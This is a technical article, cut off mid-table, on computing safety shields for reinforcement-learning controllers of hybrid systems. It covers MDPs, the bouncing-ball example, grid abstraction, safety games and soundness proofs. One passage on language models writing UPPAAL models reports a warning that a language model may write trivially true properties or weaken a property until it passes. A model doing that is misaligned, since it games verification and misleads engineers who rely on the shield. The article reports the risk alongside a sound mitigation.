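# Safety shields for systems with continuous states and hybrid dynamics

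## What a safety shield does and why continuous systems make it hard

A safety shield specifies, for each state of a controlled system, which actions keep the system safe. An engineer computes it in advance from a model of how the system behaves and a description of the states in which it must remain, then attaches it to a controller, the component that decides at regular intervals what the system does next. The shield blocks any action that isn't permitted and otherwise doesn't interfere. Most states permit several actions, and the controller chooses among them, so computer scientists also call a shield a nondeterministic safety strategy.

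Shields matter most for controllers that were not written by hand, especially those trained with reinforcement learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Communications of the ACM*, 2025) is the general survey of the subject, and its worked examples have finitely many states. The standard way of computing a shield does not work directly on cars, oil pumps and voltage converters, because their speeds, volumes and currents vary continuously.

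### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. It observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Over many episodes, the agent learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. To find it, the agent must alternate between exploitation, taking the best action it knows, and exploration, trying other actions to learn what they do.

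The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone above a city map divided into squares. In a southwest wind, a drone that heads north beside a building reaches the square to the north with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind carries it into the building.

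Nothing in this procedure keeps the drone away from the building. An agent that starts without knowledge learns about crashes by crashing, which Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) count among the technique's major limitations in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The common remedy is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. This helps, but it does not fully solve the problem, even after training has ended.

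*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a player who must keep a ball bouncing. Each hit carries a penalty of 1, and letting the ball come to rest carries a penalty of 1,000. The agent learned a strategy that needs about 48 hits in two minutes, which is close to the best possible, but it is still unsafe. This can happen because a riskier strategy can score better than a more careful one. If skipping one hit raises the chance of the ball coming to rest by 1 in 2,000, it avoids a penalty of 1 and adds only 0.5 on average. A larger penalty for letting the ball rest reduces the risk worth taking, but never to zero. Training also estimates these averages from a limited number of episodes, in which a rare failure may hardly occur. When the same researchers varied the penalty from 0 to 1,000 across five models, higher values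 made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety.

### What the shield adds

A shield takes safety out of the reward altogether. The agent remains free to chase reward, within limits that somebody has computed beforehand.

A shield's limits have to apply well before the danger is reached. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) mentions a car heading for a cliff. Braking at the edge is too late, so the shield must rule out every state from which the car can no longer stop. The paper's fuller example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. To limit wear, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after every switch. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow with no outflow add 6 litres,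 and the controller cannot close the valve during that time. Opening it at 94 litres could make an overflow unavoidable, even though the tank is in no immediate danger.

The same authors require a shield to interfere as little as possible, so it may forbid an action only if it could endanger safety. Without this requirement the problem would be trivial, since a shield could prevent a drone from colliding with anything by keeping it on the ground.

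A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Könighofer and colleagues define the terms by this position alone, so their post-shield may also be used during training. In the work on hybrid systems, the terms also indicate when the shield is applied. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) apply the pre-shield from the start of training and add the post-shield only after training ends. The timing affects performance because an agent trained without a shield may have learned a policy that the shield then keeps overriding.

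In a small demonstration in the survey, a drone had to deliver packages on a grid while a second drone flew about. The shield's model assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent ended up with a similar reward, but only after many collisions. The speedup may not carry over to other tasks, because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of this one and the shield handled it. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield can also slow learning, because the agent sees less of its environment.

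### From traffic lights to bouncing balls

The idea of one controller disabling another's actions goes back at least to the supervisory control theory of the 1980s. The word "shield" comes from hardware design, where Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, used it for a small component that corrects the output of a large one. They wanted to get around a limit of model checking, the standard automatic method for proving a design correct. A model checker establishes whether a property always holds by exploring every state that a model of the design can reach, and a complex design may have too many states to explore.

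Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The real controller may depend on car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, and proving anything about it may be infeasible. But the critical properties are few and short: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. Bloem and colleagues built the shield from such properties alone, so its size does not depend on the controller's complexity. The shield monitors the controller's output and changes it only where a property would otherwise fail.

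*Uppaal Stratego* (David, Jensen and colleagues), presented at the same 2015 conference, describes a tool that does something very similar under another name. UPPAAL is a family of verification tools from Aalborg University for systems with clocks, and an earlier member had already produced controllers for hydraulic pumps and for the climate in pig stables. *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games* (Larsen, 2019) summarises how Stratego works. The tool first drops all probabilities from the model and treats the environment as an opponent that may take any possible action. It then computes a strategy that is safe against this opponent, ideally the one that leaves the most choices open. Finally, it restores the probabilities and uses reinforcement learning to find a controller that performs well. The learning can choose only among actions the safe strategy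 allows, so the resulting controller is as safe as that strategy.

Alshiekh and colleagues then applied shields to learning agents in a 2018 AAAI paper. In their setting, the environment and a fixed shield together form another MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges under the shield.

All of this work relied on models that a computer can explore completely, either because they have finitely many states or because their only continuous quantities are clocks, for which exact symbolic methods exist. Brorholt and colleagues at Aalborg (2023) extended shielding to more general physical systems. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates their method.

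Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that reinforcement learning researchers have made little use of shields. They attribute this to missing software and to the effort of writing a model, which takes skills that many machine learning practitioners lack.

### Why a continuous state breaks the method

Model checking starts with a finished controller, whereas a related technique, synthesis, constructs a controller or shield that satisfies the property. On a finite model, synthesis also works by exhaustive search. The computer starts with the set of unsafe states. It then adds every state in which each action the agent could take might lead into the set, depending on how the environment behaves, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. On the drone's map, one of the first squares added is beside a building, because the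 wind can turn either a move north or a move east into a crash. The remaining states are safe, and the shield permits every action that is certain to keep the system within them and blocks the rest. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the model, and Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states.

The ball is a hybrid system, meaning its state changes both continuously, by differential equations, and in sudden jumps. Its state consists of its height and velocity. While the ball is in the air, gravity changes both smoothly. When it lands, its velocity reverses at once and it loses a random share of its speed. Every tenth of a second the player decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit has an effect only if the ball is at least four metres up. The player fails if the ball comes to rest on the ground. As with the car and the cliff, failure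 is certain long before it happens. Once the ball has too little energy to rise to four metres, no later hit can save it, although it may keep bouncing for a while.

Height and velocity can take infinitely many values, so a search that visits the states one by one never ends. To avoid this, an abstraction replaces the continuous model with a finite one. The usual method is to divide the state space into small boxes, called cells, and treat each cell as a single state.

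This creates two difficulties, and the milder one is the number of cells. Dividing each dimension into a hundred slices gives ten thousand cells for the ball, but a trillion for a system with six state variables.

The other difficulty is that each cell still contains infinitely many states, which can behave differently. Two balls that start in the same cell near the ground may end up far apart because one bounces within the next tenth of a second while the other is still falling. A safe shield has to account for every cell that any state in the starting cell can reach. For hybrid systems in general, determining which cells are reachable is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it correctly in every case. The ball is simple enough for an exact answer to exist, but Brorholt and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that computing it may take doubly exponential time, and that dynamics with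 trigonometric functions already make the problem undecidable.

So the exact answer has to be approximated. One option is to compute a set of cells certain to contain all the reachable ones and probably some others. This is sound, meaning that safety can be proved from the model, but it is slow and tends to forbid more than necessary. The Aalborg group instead simulates the system from a number of points in each cell and records where the runs end. This is much faster and works for almost any model that a computer can simulate, but it doesn't prove safety because it may miss a reachable cell.

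### Three kinds of guarantee

A shield's guarantee depends on how it was built. An absolute guarantee means that no run of the model ever reaches an unsafe state, whatever the environment does. A probabilistic guarantee puts an upper bound on the chance of reaching one, often within a fixed number of steps. A statistical guarantee uses many simulated runs to give an interval for the chance of failure, at a chosen level of confidence.

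Ruling out all risk can reduce performance or be impossible. In another demonstration from the survey, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone the long way around the buildings. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps let it fly between them, and agents with these shields earned more reward than the agent with the zero-risk shield or the one with no shield. However, standard probabilistic shields consider one decision at a time, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can let the total risk over a whole run exceed the limit.

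The evidence for the bouncing ball is statistical. Brorholt and colleagues tested their 2025 tool's shield, with a learned controller inside it, in 10,000 simulated two-minute games, and the ball never came to rest. With 99% confidence, this puts the chance of failure in one game at no more than 0.053%. The result is strong for this controller in this simulator, but it does not prove that failure cannot occur.

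These guarantees apply only to the model. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, or a camera system misclassifies an obstacle as open road, the shield doesn't protect against that omission or error. In the lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) calls the availability of an accurate world model the central assumption of the approach.

### The order of the work

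To build a shield for a hybrid system, an engineer first writes down the model, the time between decisions and the set of safe states. The engineer then divides the states into a grid of cells and solves a game on it between the controller and a hostile environment. The solution is the shield. Solving the game requires knowing which cells each action can reach, and the method used to find them determines how much of the result is proved and how much needs testing. Random disturbances with no upper limit require a different kind of shield, which bounds a probability. If the grid is too large, a change of coordinates or a coarser division may make it small enough. The finished shield has to fit into the memory of a small device, and a controller has to learn with the shield in place. The engineer also has to account for errors in the model and the sensors. Systems too large for any grid need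 methods that don't use one.

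## Writing the model and the safety property

The first step is to write the model, because the shield's guarantee applies only to that model. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) define one class of model for the decisions and another for the motion, then combine them.

### From continuous motion to separate decisions

The model of the decisions is a Euclidean Markov decision process, an MDP whose states are points in space. It consists of:

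- a closed and bounded region *S* of *k*-dimensional space, whose points are the states, including an initial state *s*₀
- a finite set of actions
- a function *T* that gives, for each state *s* and action *a*, a probability density over *S* for the next state
- a cost for each transition, and a set of goal states.

The model needs densities because a single point in a continuous space usually has probability zero. If the density *T*(*s*, *a*) is positive at *s*′, action *a* can lead from *s* to *s*′. Only the learning agent uses the costs and goals.

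A run is a sequence *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, … in which each action can lead from the state before it to the state after it. The safety property is a set φ of states, and a run is safe if all its states lie in φ. Every run that uses only the actions a shield permits must be safe, however unlikely it is.

The model of the motion is a stochastic hybrid system. It has the same region *S* but no controller, and three functions describe how the state changes:

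- The flow *F*(*s*, *t*) gives the state after *t* seconds of smooth motion from *s*. It usually comes from differential equations.
- The function μ(*s*) gives a probability density for the time until the next jump.
- The function η(*s*) gives a probability density for the state just after a jump from *s*.

To simulate the system, a computer draws a waiting time from μ, follows *F* for that long, draws a new state from η and starts again. If the waiting time or the new state is certain, its density puts all its weight on one point.

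A hybrid Markov decision process joins the two models. It adds a control period *P* and a function *N*, where *N*(*s*, *a*) is the density of the state immediately after the controller takes action *a* in state *s*. The hybrid system then runs for *P* seconds, with as many jumps as fit into that time, and the controller decides again. If Δ stands for the density of the state at the end of the period, the transition function is

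*T*(*s*, *a*) = Δ after *P* seconds, starting from *N*(*s*, *a*).

The result is a Euclidean MDP. It records where each period starts and where it can end, and nothing of the path between.

### The bouncing ball in full

The ball's state is a pair (*p*, *v*) of height in metres and velocity in metres per second, with upward velocities positive. It starts at rest at a random height between 7 and 10 metres. In the air it obeys

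*p*′ = *v* and *v*′ = −9.81,

so after *t* seconds without a bounce its state is

*F*((*p*, *v*), *t*) = (*p* + *vt* − (9.81/2)*t*², *v* − 9.81*t*).

Setting the height to zero gives the time of the next bounce, (*v* + √(*v*² + 2 · 9.81 · *p*)) / 9.81 seconds. The bounce multiplies the velocity by −β, where β is drawn uniformly at random between 0.85 and 0.97, so the ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed.

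The control period *P* is 0.1 seconds. The action *nohit* changes nothing, and *hit* has an effect only if *p* is at least 4. If the ball is falling at 4 m/s or less, a hit sets its velocity to −4. If it is rising at velocity *v*, a hit sends it down at a random velocity between −*v* − 4 and −0.9*v* − 4. The ball is dead if *p* ≤ 0.01 and |*v*| ≤ 1, and the safety property φ contains every other state.

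Suppose the ball starts a 0.1-second period half a metre up and falling at 6 m/s, too low for a hit to affect it. It lands after 0.078 seconds at 6.8 m/s and leaves the ground at between 5.8 and 6.6 m/s. At the end of the period, 0.022 seconds later, it is between 12 and 14 centimetres up and rising at between 5.5 and 6.4 m/s. The Euclidean MDP includes only this range of outcomes and omits the bounce.

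This ball will violate φ whatever the controller does, because it would have to leave the ground at about 8.9 m/s to rise to 4 metres. The modeller doesn't need to put that speed into φ, since solving the game finds the states from which a violation is unavoidable.

In UPPAAL, engineers draw such a model as a set of automata. An automaton has locations, each with its own differential equations, and edges that represent jumps. A guard is a condition under which an edge's jump may happen. An invariant is a condition that must hold while the system stays in a location, so it can force a jump. Zaytsev (2025), in *Comparing the Modeling Capabilities of UPPAAL and RealySt for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, notes that a model deadlocks if an invariant is about to fail and no guard permits a jump. Confusing guards with invariants can therefore add behaviour to the model that the real system lacks or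 remove behaviour that it has.

### Which variables the grid needs

Besides height and velocity, the ball's full UPPAAL model has a clock *x* that measures the time since the last decision, a counter *c* for the number of hits and a location for the player. Dividing *x* into ten slices would increase the ball's grid in UPPAAL Coshy from 1.43 million cells to 14.3 million.

The tool therefore lets the user leave variables out. A simulation still needs a value for every variable, so the tool sets each omitted one to its initial value in the model. Brorholt and colleagues suggest omitting a variable if it always has the same value when the controller acts, or if it only keeps track of performance. All three of the ball's extra variables qualify, because the clock is always zero when the controller acts, the player is always in the location where it chooses an action, and the counter has no effect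 on the ball.

Omitting a state variable that affects safety makes the shield unsound. The 2023 paper includes an example in which an industrial pump must keep the volume of oil in a tank between two limits while machines draw oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds. A volume that is safe just before a quiet phase may be too low just before a busy one. If the modeller left out the position in the cycle, the tool would start every simulation at the same point in the pattern, and the shield would permit actions that are safe only at that point. The computation would finish without any sign of the error. UPPAAL's official documentation, *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, advises users to include all state variables except those, such as costs, that cannot affect safety.

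### When the state has no natural limits

The definition of a Euclidean MDP requires a bounded region, but the right bounds are often hard to find. For the ball, the 2023 paper uses heights up to 10 metres and speeds up to 14 m/s, the speed at which a ball dropped from 10 metres lands. But hits add energy, so the ball can exceed this limit. A ball hit while rising through 4 metres at 10 m/s starts down at 13 to 14 m/s and lands even faster.

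The 2025 tool accepts bounds that the system can leave. In its version of the example the height runs from 0 to 11 metres and the velocity from −13 to 13 m/s. Every simulation that ends outside goes to a single dummy cell, from which no action leads back. The user chooses how the tool treats this cell:

| Setting | Treatment of a run that leaves the bounds | Effect on the ball's shield |
|---|---|---|
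| Error (the default) | The computation stops with an error | No shield until the user changes the bounds or the setting |
| Always safe | The dummy cell counts as safe | The more permissive shield |
| Always unsafe | The dummy cell counts as unsafe | The shield forbids hits that would make the ball too fast |
| Automatic | The tool samples states outside the bounds and treats the cell as unsafe if any of them is | The same shield as "always unsafe" |

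With the automatic setting, the tool treats the whole outside as unsafe here because one of the sampled states counts as stopped. In that state the ball is at a height of 22 metres with a velocity of 26 m/s. This is a poor reason for caution, since runs may never reach that state.

Treating states outside the grid as safe is reasonable for the ball. A ball that lands at 13 m/s leaves the ground at 11 m/s or more and rises above 6 metres, where the player can hit it again. But the modeller has to supply this argument, because the game does not include what happens after a run enters the dummy cell. In a water tank, the same setting could count an overflow as safe. In an example from UPPAAL's documentation, the water level must stay between 0 and 10, but the grid extends from −1 to 11, so a slight overflow lands in an ordinary unsafe cell and only a large one leaves the grid.

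### When the controller decides

The 2023 method requires a fixed time between decisions. UPPAAL Coshy allows this time to vary because it runs each simulation until the controller next has a choice. To demonstrate this, Brorholt and colleagues let the player wait between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds, and obtained a slightly different shield.

Variable timing can also keep a model small. In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after a switch. If the model uses a fixed period of one second, its state must include a counter for the remaining seconds. A model with no decision points during those three seconds could omit the counter.

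Models with random waiting times can look the same and still give different probabilities, as Zaytsev found by comparing UPPAAL with RealySt, a tool that computes probabilities by exact reachability analysis and numerical integration. One cause is how a model handles a random delay that expires when its jump is impossible. Some formalisms draw another delay, while others let the delay run only while the jump is possible. The two tools' results agreed where their rules matched, but not where UPPAAL had to approximate continuous noise by small random steps. For a shield that allows no risk, such differences matter only if they change which outcomes are possible, though they can still change the failure rate measured in simulation.

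### Safety between decisions

The definition of a safe run covers only the states at decision points. For example, a ball that leaves the ground at 0.9 m/s counts as dead while it is within a centimetre of the ground. This lasts about 0.012 seconds after that bounce and another 0.012 seconds before the next bounce, which comes 0.18 seconds after the first. Decisions 0.1 seconds apart can miss both moments. This does little harm, because the ball keeps losing energy and will be on the ground at a later decision. But a voltage converter's output could briefly exceed its limit and return before the next decision, and a check at decision points would never detect it.

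An error state that the system cannot leave solves the problem. In the 2025 version of the ball, a bounce at very low speed moves the ball to a location named Stop, and the safety property is that the ball is never in Stop. If the ball stops at any time during a period, it is still in Stop at the next decision. A converter model could have a similar edge to an error location, taken as soon as the voltage passes its limit.

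This also makes the cells easier to classify. Each cell belongs to exactly one location, so the tool can determine whether the whole cell violates the property by checking a single state. However, the grid is larger, as half of the ball's 1.43 million cells belong to Stop.

Safety filters, which override a controller only when the state reaches a computed boundary, have a related problem. A filter may be provably safe in continuous time, but the proof assumes that it can act at the instant the state touches the boundary. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) shows that with a digital controller, the state can cross between two updates into the region from which no action prevents a violation. The paper enlarges that region by a strip too wide for the system to cross in one update interval. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk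 Assessment* (2024) instead adds a margin to the safety condition, proportional to the interval and to the greatest speed at which the state can change.

A grid-based shield doesn't react late in this way, because the game covers the next full period. It still needs the error location to catch violations that begin and end within a period.

### When safety depends on the past

So far each state has been safe or unsafe by itself, but some requirements concern change over time. A car may have to obey a speed limit, avoid hard braking and keep its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, low enough to prevent injuries. If the model includes speed as a variable, as the ball's does, a speed limit is an ordinary safety property. Otherwise the shield has to calculate the speed from past positions.

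Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, do this for models with finitely many states by replacing derivatives with differences between successive states. With positions *s*ₜ and a time step of 1, the speed is *s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁, the acceleration is *s*ₜ − 2*s*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ₋₂, and the jerk is *s*ₜ − 3*s*ₜ₋₁ + 3*s*ₜ₋₂ − *s*ₜ₋₃. A limit on the *k*-th derivative therefore depends on the last *k* + 1 states. Conversely, any condition on *k* + 1 successive states can be written as a combination of limits on derivatives up to the *k*-th. The method thus covers requirements such as braking harder the closer the car is to a wall.

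The simplest way to build the shield is to treat each sequence of *k* + 1 states as one large state and then solve the usual safety game. Cano and colleagues prove that sequences of *k* states are enough, because the game also checks the next state, which completes the longer sequence. They also prove that shorter sequences can be insufficient. In their counterexample, the environment reveals a bit, and the controller passes through *k* − 1 identical cells and must then reproduce the bit. If the controller stores only the last *k* − 1 states, its memory is the same whichever bit it received.

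With this memory, the computing time grows in the worst case with |*S*|^(*k*+1) · |*Act*|, where |*S*| is the number of states and |*Act*| the number of actions. For a grid the size of the ball's, even a limit on the first derivative would give about two trillion pairs of cells. Real systems move only a short distance per step, so most of these sequences never occur and the algorithm can skip them. It can also check the limits in order, first position, then speed, then acceleration, and drop each sequence as soon as it fails.

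In tests on a simulated car, with limits up to the third derivative on a small grid, the simplest method took 39.7 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory. Storing one state fewer cut this to 1.9 seconds and 0.2 gigabytes, and adding the limits in order cut the time to 1.4 seconds. On a much larger grid, only the last method finished within the 60-second timeout. When the car could also move faster and the limits were looser, no method did. Adding the limits in order helped most when the early limits ruled out many sequences, and was slightly slower in one case where they ruled out few.

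A limit on acceleration can't be evaluated until the car has reached its third position in a run, so a formula that combines it with a ban on hitting the wall leaves the first two positions unchecked. The version that adds the limits in order avoids this by enforcing each one as soon as there are enough states to check it.

Cano and colleagues do not say how such a shield affects the continuous system behind a finite model. On a grid, the difference between two cells gives only a rough estimate of the speed, since the true state may lie anywhere within each cell. When a hybrid system has a known equation for the speed or acceleration, adding that quantity as a variable is more direct, though it too enlarges the grid.

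### Models written by language models

Language models can now do much of the work of writing a model. In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) connected UPPAAL to a language model that can edit a model, run the verifier and read the results. They describe seven sessions with Anthropic's Claude, each taking 4 to 12 user prompts. Claude explained or repaired an existing model in three sessions and wrote one from scratch in the other four. It fixed a lane-change model that the researchers had repeatedly failed to repair. In a 17-minute session, it also found that a sorting machine let some boxes through because all the boxes shared one timer, which each new box reset.

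None of the sessions computed a shield, but one came close. Claude modelled a storm water pond and had UPPAAL learn a controller that adjusts the outlet every half hour. The first controller kept the water very low, because the heaviest rain brought in 180 cubic metres a minute and the open outlet drained only 60. Doubling the outlet allowed a higher average level with less severe overflows. Even this model would be useless for a shield that allows no risk, because the heaviest rain still brings in water faster than the outlet drains it, and the model puts no upper limit on how long that rain lasts. Worst-case rain could therefore make the pond overflow whatever the controller did.

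In the four sessions that the paper reports in detail, the verifier also refuted two of Claude's predictions and exposed three defects in a model of network traffic. One defect was an event that could never happen in the model because of how Claude had written its guard. A shield computed from that model would not protect against the event.

Dolog and colleagues rate the models very highly, but each case is a single session, and they call their conclusions "judgements rather than measurements". Measurements for TLA+, another specification language, are much less favourable. In *TLA+-Bench* (2026), language models wrote specifications from descriptions in ordinary English, and the best got 26% right. These models took a fixed test, whereas Claude had a user to guide it and a verifier to correct it. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes an error that a syntax check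 cannot find. A language model merged two successive steps of a program into one, which removed states that the real program enters every time it elects a leader. In a shield's model, the same kind of error would omit states that an action can reach.

A verifier checks a model against a property, but it does not check the model against the real system. Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model may choose the wrong abstraction, write a property that holds trivially, or weaken a property until it passes. To guard against trivial properties, they trust a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken model. The sorting machine example passed this test, since UPPAAL reported the violations again when Claude put the single timer back.

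A shield's model also needs to be checked to confirm that it can reach the unsafe state. If a faulty guard kept the ball from ever entering Stop, the tool would permit every action everywhere, and every simulated test would show no safety violations. Brorholt and colleagues ruled this out for their model before computing the shield. They simulated 10,000 games with a player that never hits the ball, and the ball ended up in Stop in every game.

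## Dividing the state space into cells and solving the safety game

After finishing the model, the engineer divides its states into cells and solves a safety game on the cells. Control theorists call this approach abstraction-based control and use it to build complete controllers as well as shields. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) splits the work into three stages: approximate the system by a finite grid, solve the control problem on the grid, and translate the solution back to the continuous system.

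### The grid and its transitions

In the 2025 tool of Brorholt and colleagues, the user chooses a cell width γᵢ for each dimension *i* and an offset ωᵢ, the point where the grid starts. The grid cuts the dimension into the intervals

[ωᵢ + *p*ᵢγᵢ, ωᵢ + (*p*ᵢ + 1)γᵢ) for *p*ᵢ = 0, 1, 2, …

A cell is a box with one such interval in each dimension. Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end, so every state *s* lies in exactly one cell, written [*s*].

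The 2023 method used the same width in every dimension. Grids with a separate width for each dimension can need fewer cells, because a height in metres and a velocity in metres per second rarely need the same precision. The number of cells still grows quickly as the widths shrink. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues (2023) report about 900,000 cells at a width of 0.02 and 3.6 million at 0.01. Boxes are convenient because a computer can store the whole grid as a few bounds and widths, but the theory works for any division of the state space into cells that don't overlap.

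An action *a* leads from cell *C* to cell *C*′ if taking *a* in some state in *C* can bring the system to some state in *C*′. This means that the model's density *T* satisfies *T*(*s*, *a*)(*s*′) > 0 for some *s* in *C* and *s*′ in *C*′. Post(*C*, *a*) is the set of all cells that *a* leads to from *C*.

This definition discards the probabilities and the position of the state within its cell. If a single state near one edge of *C* can reach *C*′, the transition applies to all of *C*.

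In practice, the computed sets are often only approximations. For now, we assume that they are complete, meaning that Post(*C*, *a*) contains every cell the system can reach, and possibly others.

Completeness also covers runs that leave the grid. Suppose an action *a* always drives the system out of bounds from cell *C*, and the computation drops those runs. Post(*C*, *a*) would then be empty, so the shield would permit the action because the set contains no unsafe cells. The dummy cell for everything outside the bounds prevents this, because every run then ends in some cell.

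### The game and the safe cells

In the safety game, the controller picks an action *a* in the current cell *C*, and the environment picks the next cell from Post(*C*, *a*). The environment wins if the game ever reaches a cell that does not lie entirely within the safety property φ. The controller wins if the game continues forever without reaching such a cell. A cell that lies only partly within φ counts as unsafe because the state may be in the part outside φ.

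The safe cells are the cells from which the controller can win. They form the largest set *W* that satisfies

*W* = {*C* : *C* ⊆ φ, and Post(*C*, *a*) ⊆ *W* for at least one action *a*}.

A safe cell satisfies the safety property and has an action after which every possible next cell is also safe. The same action must work from every state in the cell, whatever the environment does.

The equation defines *W* in terms of itself, so it can have several solutions. The empty set is always one, because no action can lead only to cells in an empty set. *W* is therefore defined as the largest solution.

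To find it, the computer starts with *W*₀, the set of all cells that lie within φ, and repeats the step

*W*ₙ₊₁ = {*C* in *W*₀ : Post(*C*, *a*) ⊆ *W*ₙ for at least one action *a*}

until a round changes nothing. After *n* rounds, the remaining cells are those from which the controller can guarantee safety for at least *n* steps.

The iteration ends because the sets can only shrink and the grid has finitely many cells. *W*₁ is part of *W*₀ by definition. A smaller set on the right-hand side makes the condition harder to meet, so *W*₂ is part of *W*₁, and so on. Every round except the last removes at least one cell, so a grid of *N* cells needs at most *N* + 1 rounds.

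The result is also the largest solution. Any solution *V* lies within *W*₀, and each cell of *V* has an action that leads only to cells of *V*. If *V* lies within *W*ₙ, those cells are all in *W*ₙ, so the next round keeps every cell of *V*. No round therefore removes a cell of *V*, and the result contains every solution. Brorholt and colleagues derive both facts from Tarski's fixed-point theorem.

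A program that works backwards from the unsafe cells is faster than one that rechecks every cell in every round. Whenever it removes a cell, it looks up which actions in other cells can lead there and deletes them. If that leaves a cell without actions, the program removes that cell as well. It handles each transition once, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives the same bound for safety games. On a grid, there can be far more transitions than cells, because one action may lead from one cell to dozens of others.

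### The most permissive shield

Once *W* is known, the shield follows directly. In each safe cell it permits the actions

ν(*C*) = {*a* : Post(*C*, *a*) ⊆ *W*}.

Every cell in *W* has at least one such action. Cano and colleagues make this part of the definition of a winning strategy. This requirement excludes a rule that forbids every action, which would never allow an unsafe step but would leave the controller with no action to take.

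No other safe strategy on the same grid permits an action that ν forbids in a safe cell. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves this for safety games in general. The environment can force a violation from any cell that the iteration removed. A cell removed in the first round has no action that is certain to stay within φ. Every action from a cell removed later could lead to an unsafe cell or to one removed earlier, so the environment can move back through the rounds until it reaches a violation. A safe strategy therefore cannot permit an action that might leave *W*, and ν forbids only those actions.

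The most permissive shield is also unique and needs no memory of earlier cells, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes. *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (Ehlers and Moldovan, 2012) points out that every safe strategy that assigns one action to each cell is a special case of this shield. Conversely, choosing any permitted action in each safe cell gives a safe controller.

Bernet and colleagues also show that a most permissive strategy exists only for games that are essentially safety games. For example, a drone that must eventually deliver a package may wait any finite number of minutes before setting off. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all these delays, but then it would also allow the drone to wait at every step, so the drone could wait forever. This is a good reason to put only safety into the shield and leave goals such as delivery to the agent's reward.

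### Why a shield for the cells protects the continuous system

On the real system, the shield looks up the current cell and permits the actions listed for it. As a formula, σ(*s*) = ν([*s*]). The soundness theorem states that σ keeps every run safe if the run starts in a safe cell and the transitions are complete. The proof follows a run one step at a time:

1. Suppose the current state *s* lies in a safe cell *C*. This is true at the start by assumption.
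2. The controller takes an action *a* from ν(*C*), which is not empty, and the system moves to a new state *s*′ in some cell *C*′.
3. Because *s* lies in *C* and can reach *s*′, the definition of a transition puts *C*′ in Post(*C*, *a*).
4. Every cell in Post(*C*, *a*) is safe, because ν permits *a*. So *C*′ is safe, *s*′ lies within φ, and the argument applies again from *s*′.

The third step must include every possible transition. If the computation missed the transition from *C* to *C*′, the shield might permit an action that leads to an unsafe cell. An extra transition leaves the proof valid and can only make *W* smaller and the shield stricter.

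The proof never uses the exact position of *s* within its cell, so the shield needs only the cell. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) describes two problems with the common methods of linking a finite model to a continuous system. The resulting controller may need the exact state, which sensors often can't provide, and it may have to store the whole finite model, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions. The paper defines a stricter link and proves that it is both sufficient and necessary for a controller that receives only the current cell. The grid meets this definition because an action the shield permits in a cell is available and safe in every state of that cell.

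### A tank that the coarse grid cannot handle

By the theorem, a shield for the cells gives a shield for the system, but a system can have a safe strategy even when its grid has none.

The level in a tank must stay in [0, 3). At each step the controller chooses "on", which raises the level by between 1.0 and 1.4, or "off", which lowers it by the same range. With cells of width 1, the possible levels after one step are:

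| Cell | After "on" | After "off" |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1) | [1.0, 2.4) | [−1.4, 0), too low |
| [1, 2) | [2.0, 3.4), possibly too high | [−0.4, 1.0), possibly too low |
| [2, 3) | [3.0, 4.4), too high | [0.6, 2.0) |

All three cells lie within the limits, so *W*₀ contains all of them. The middle cell has no safe action, so the first round removes it. The bottom cell has only "on" and the top cell has only "off". Both actions can lead to the middle cell, so the second round removes the bottom and top cells. No cells are left, so there is no shield.

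Now halve the width:

| Cell | After "on" | After "off" | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5) | [1.0, 1.9) | [−1.4, −0.5), too low | on |
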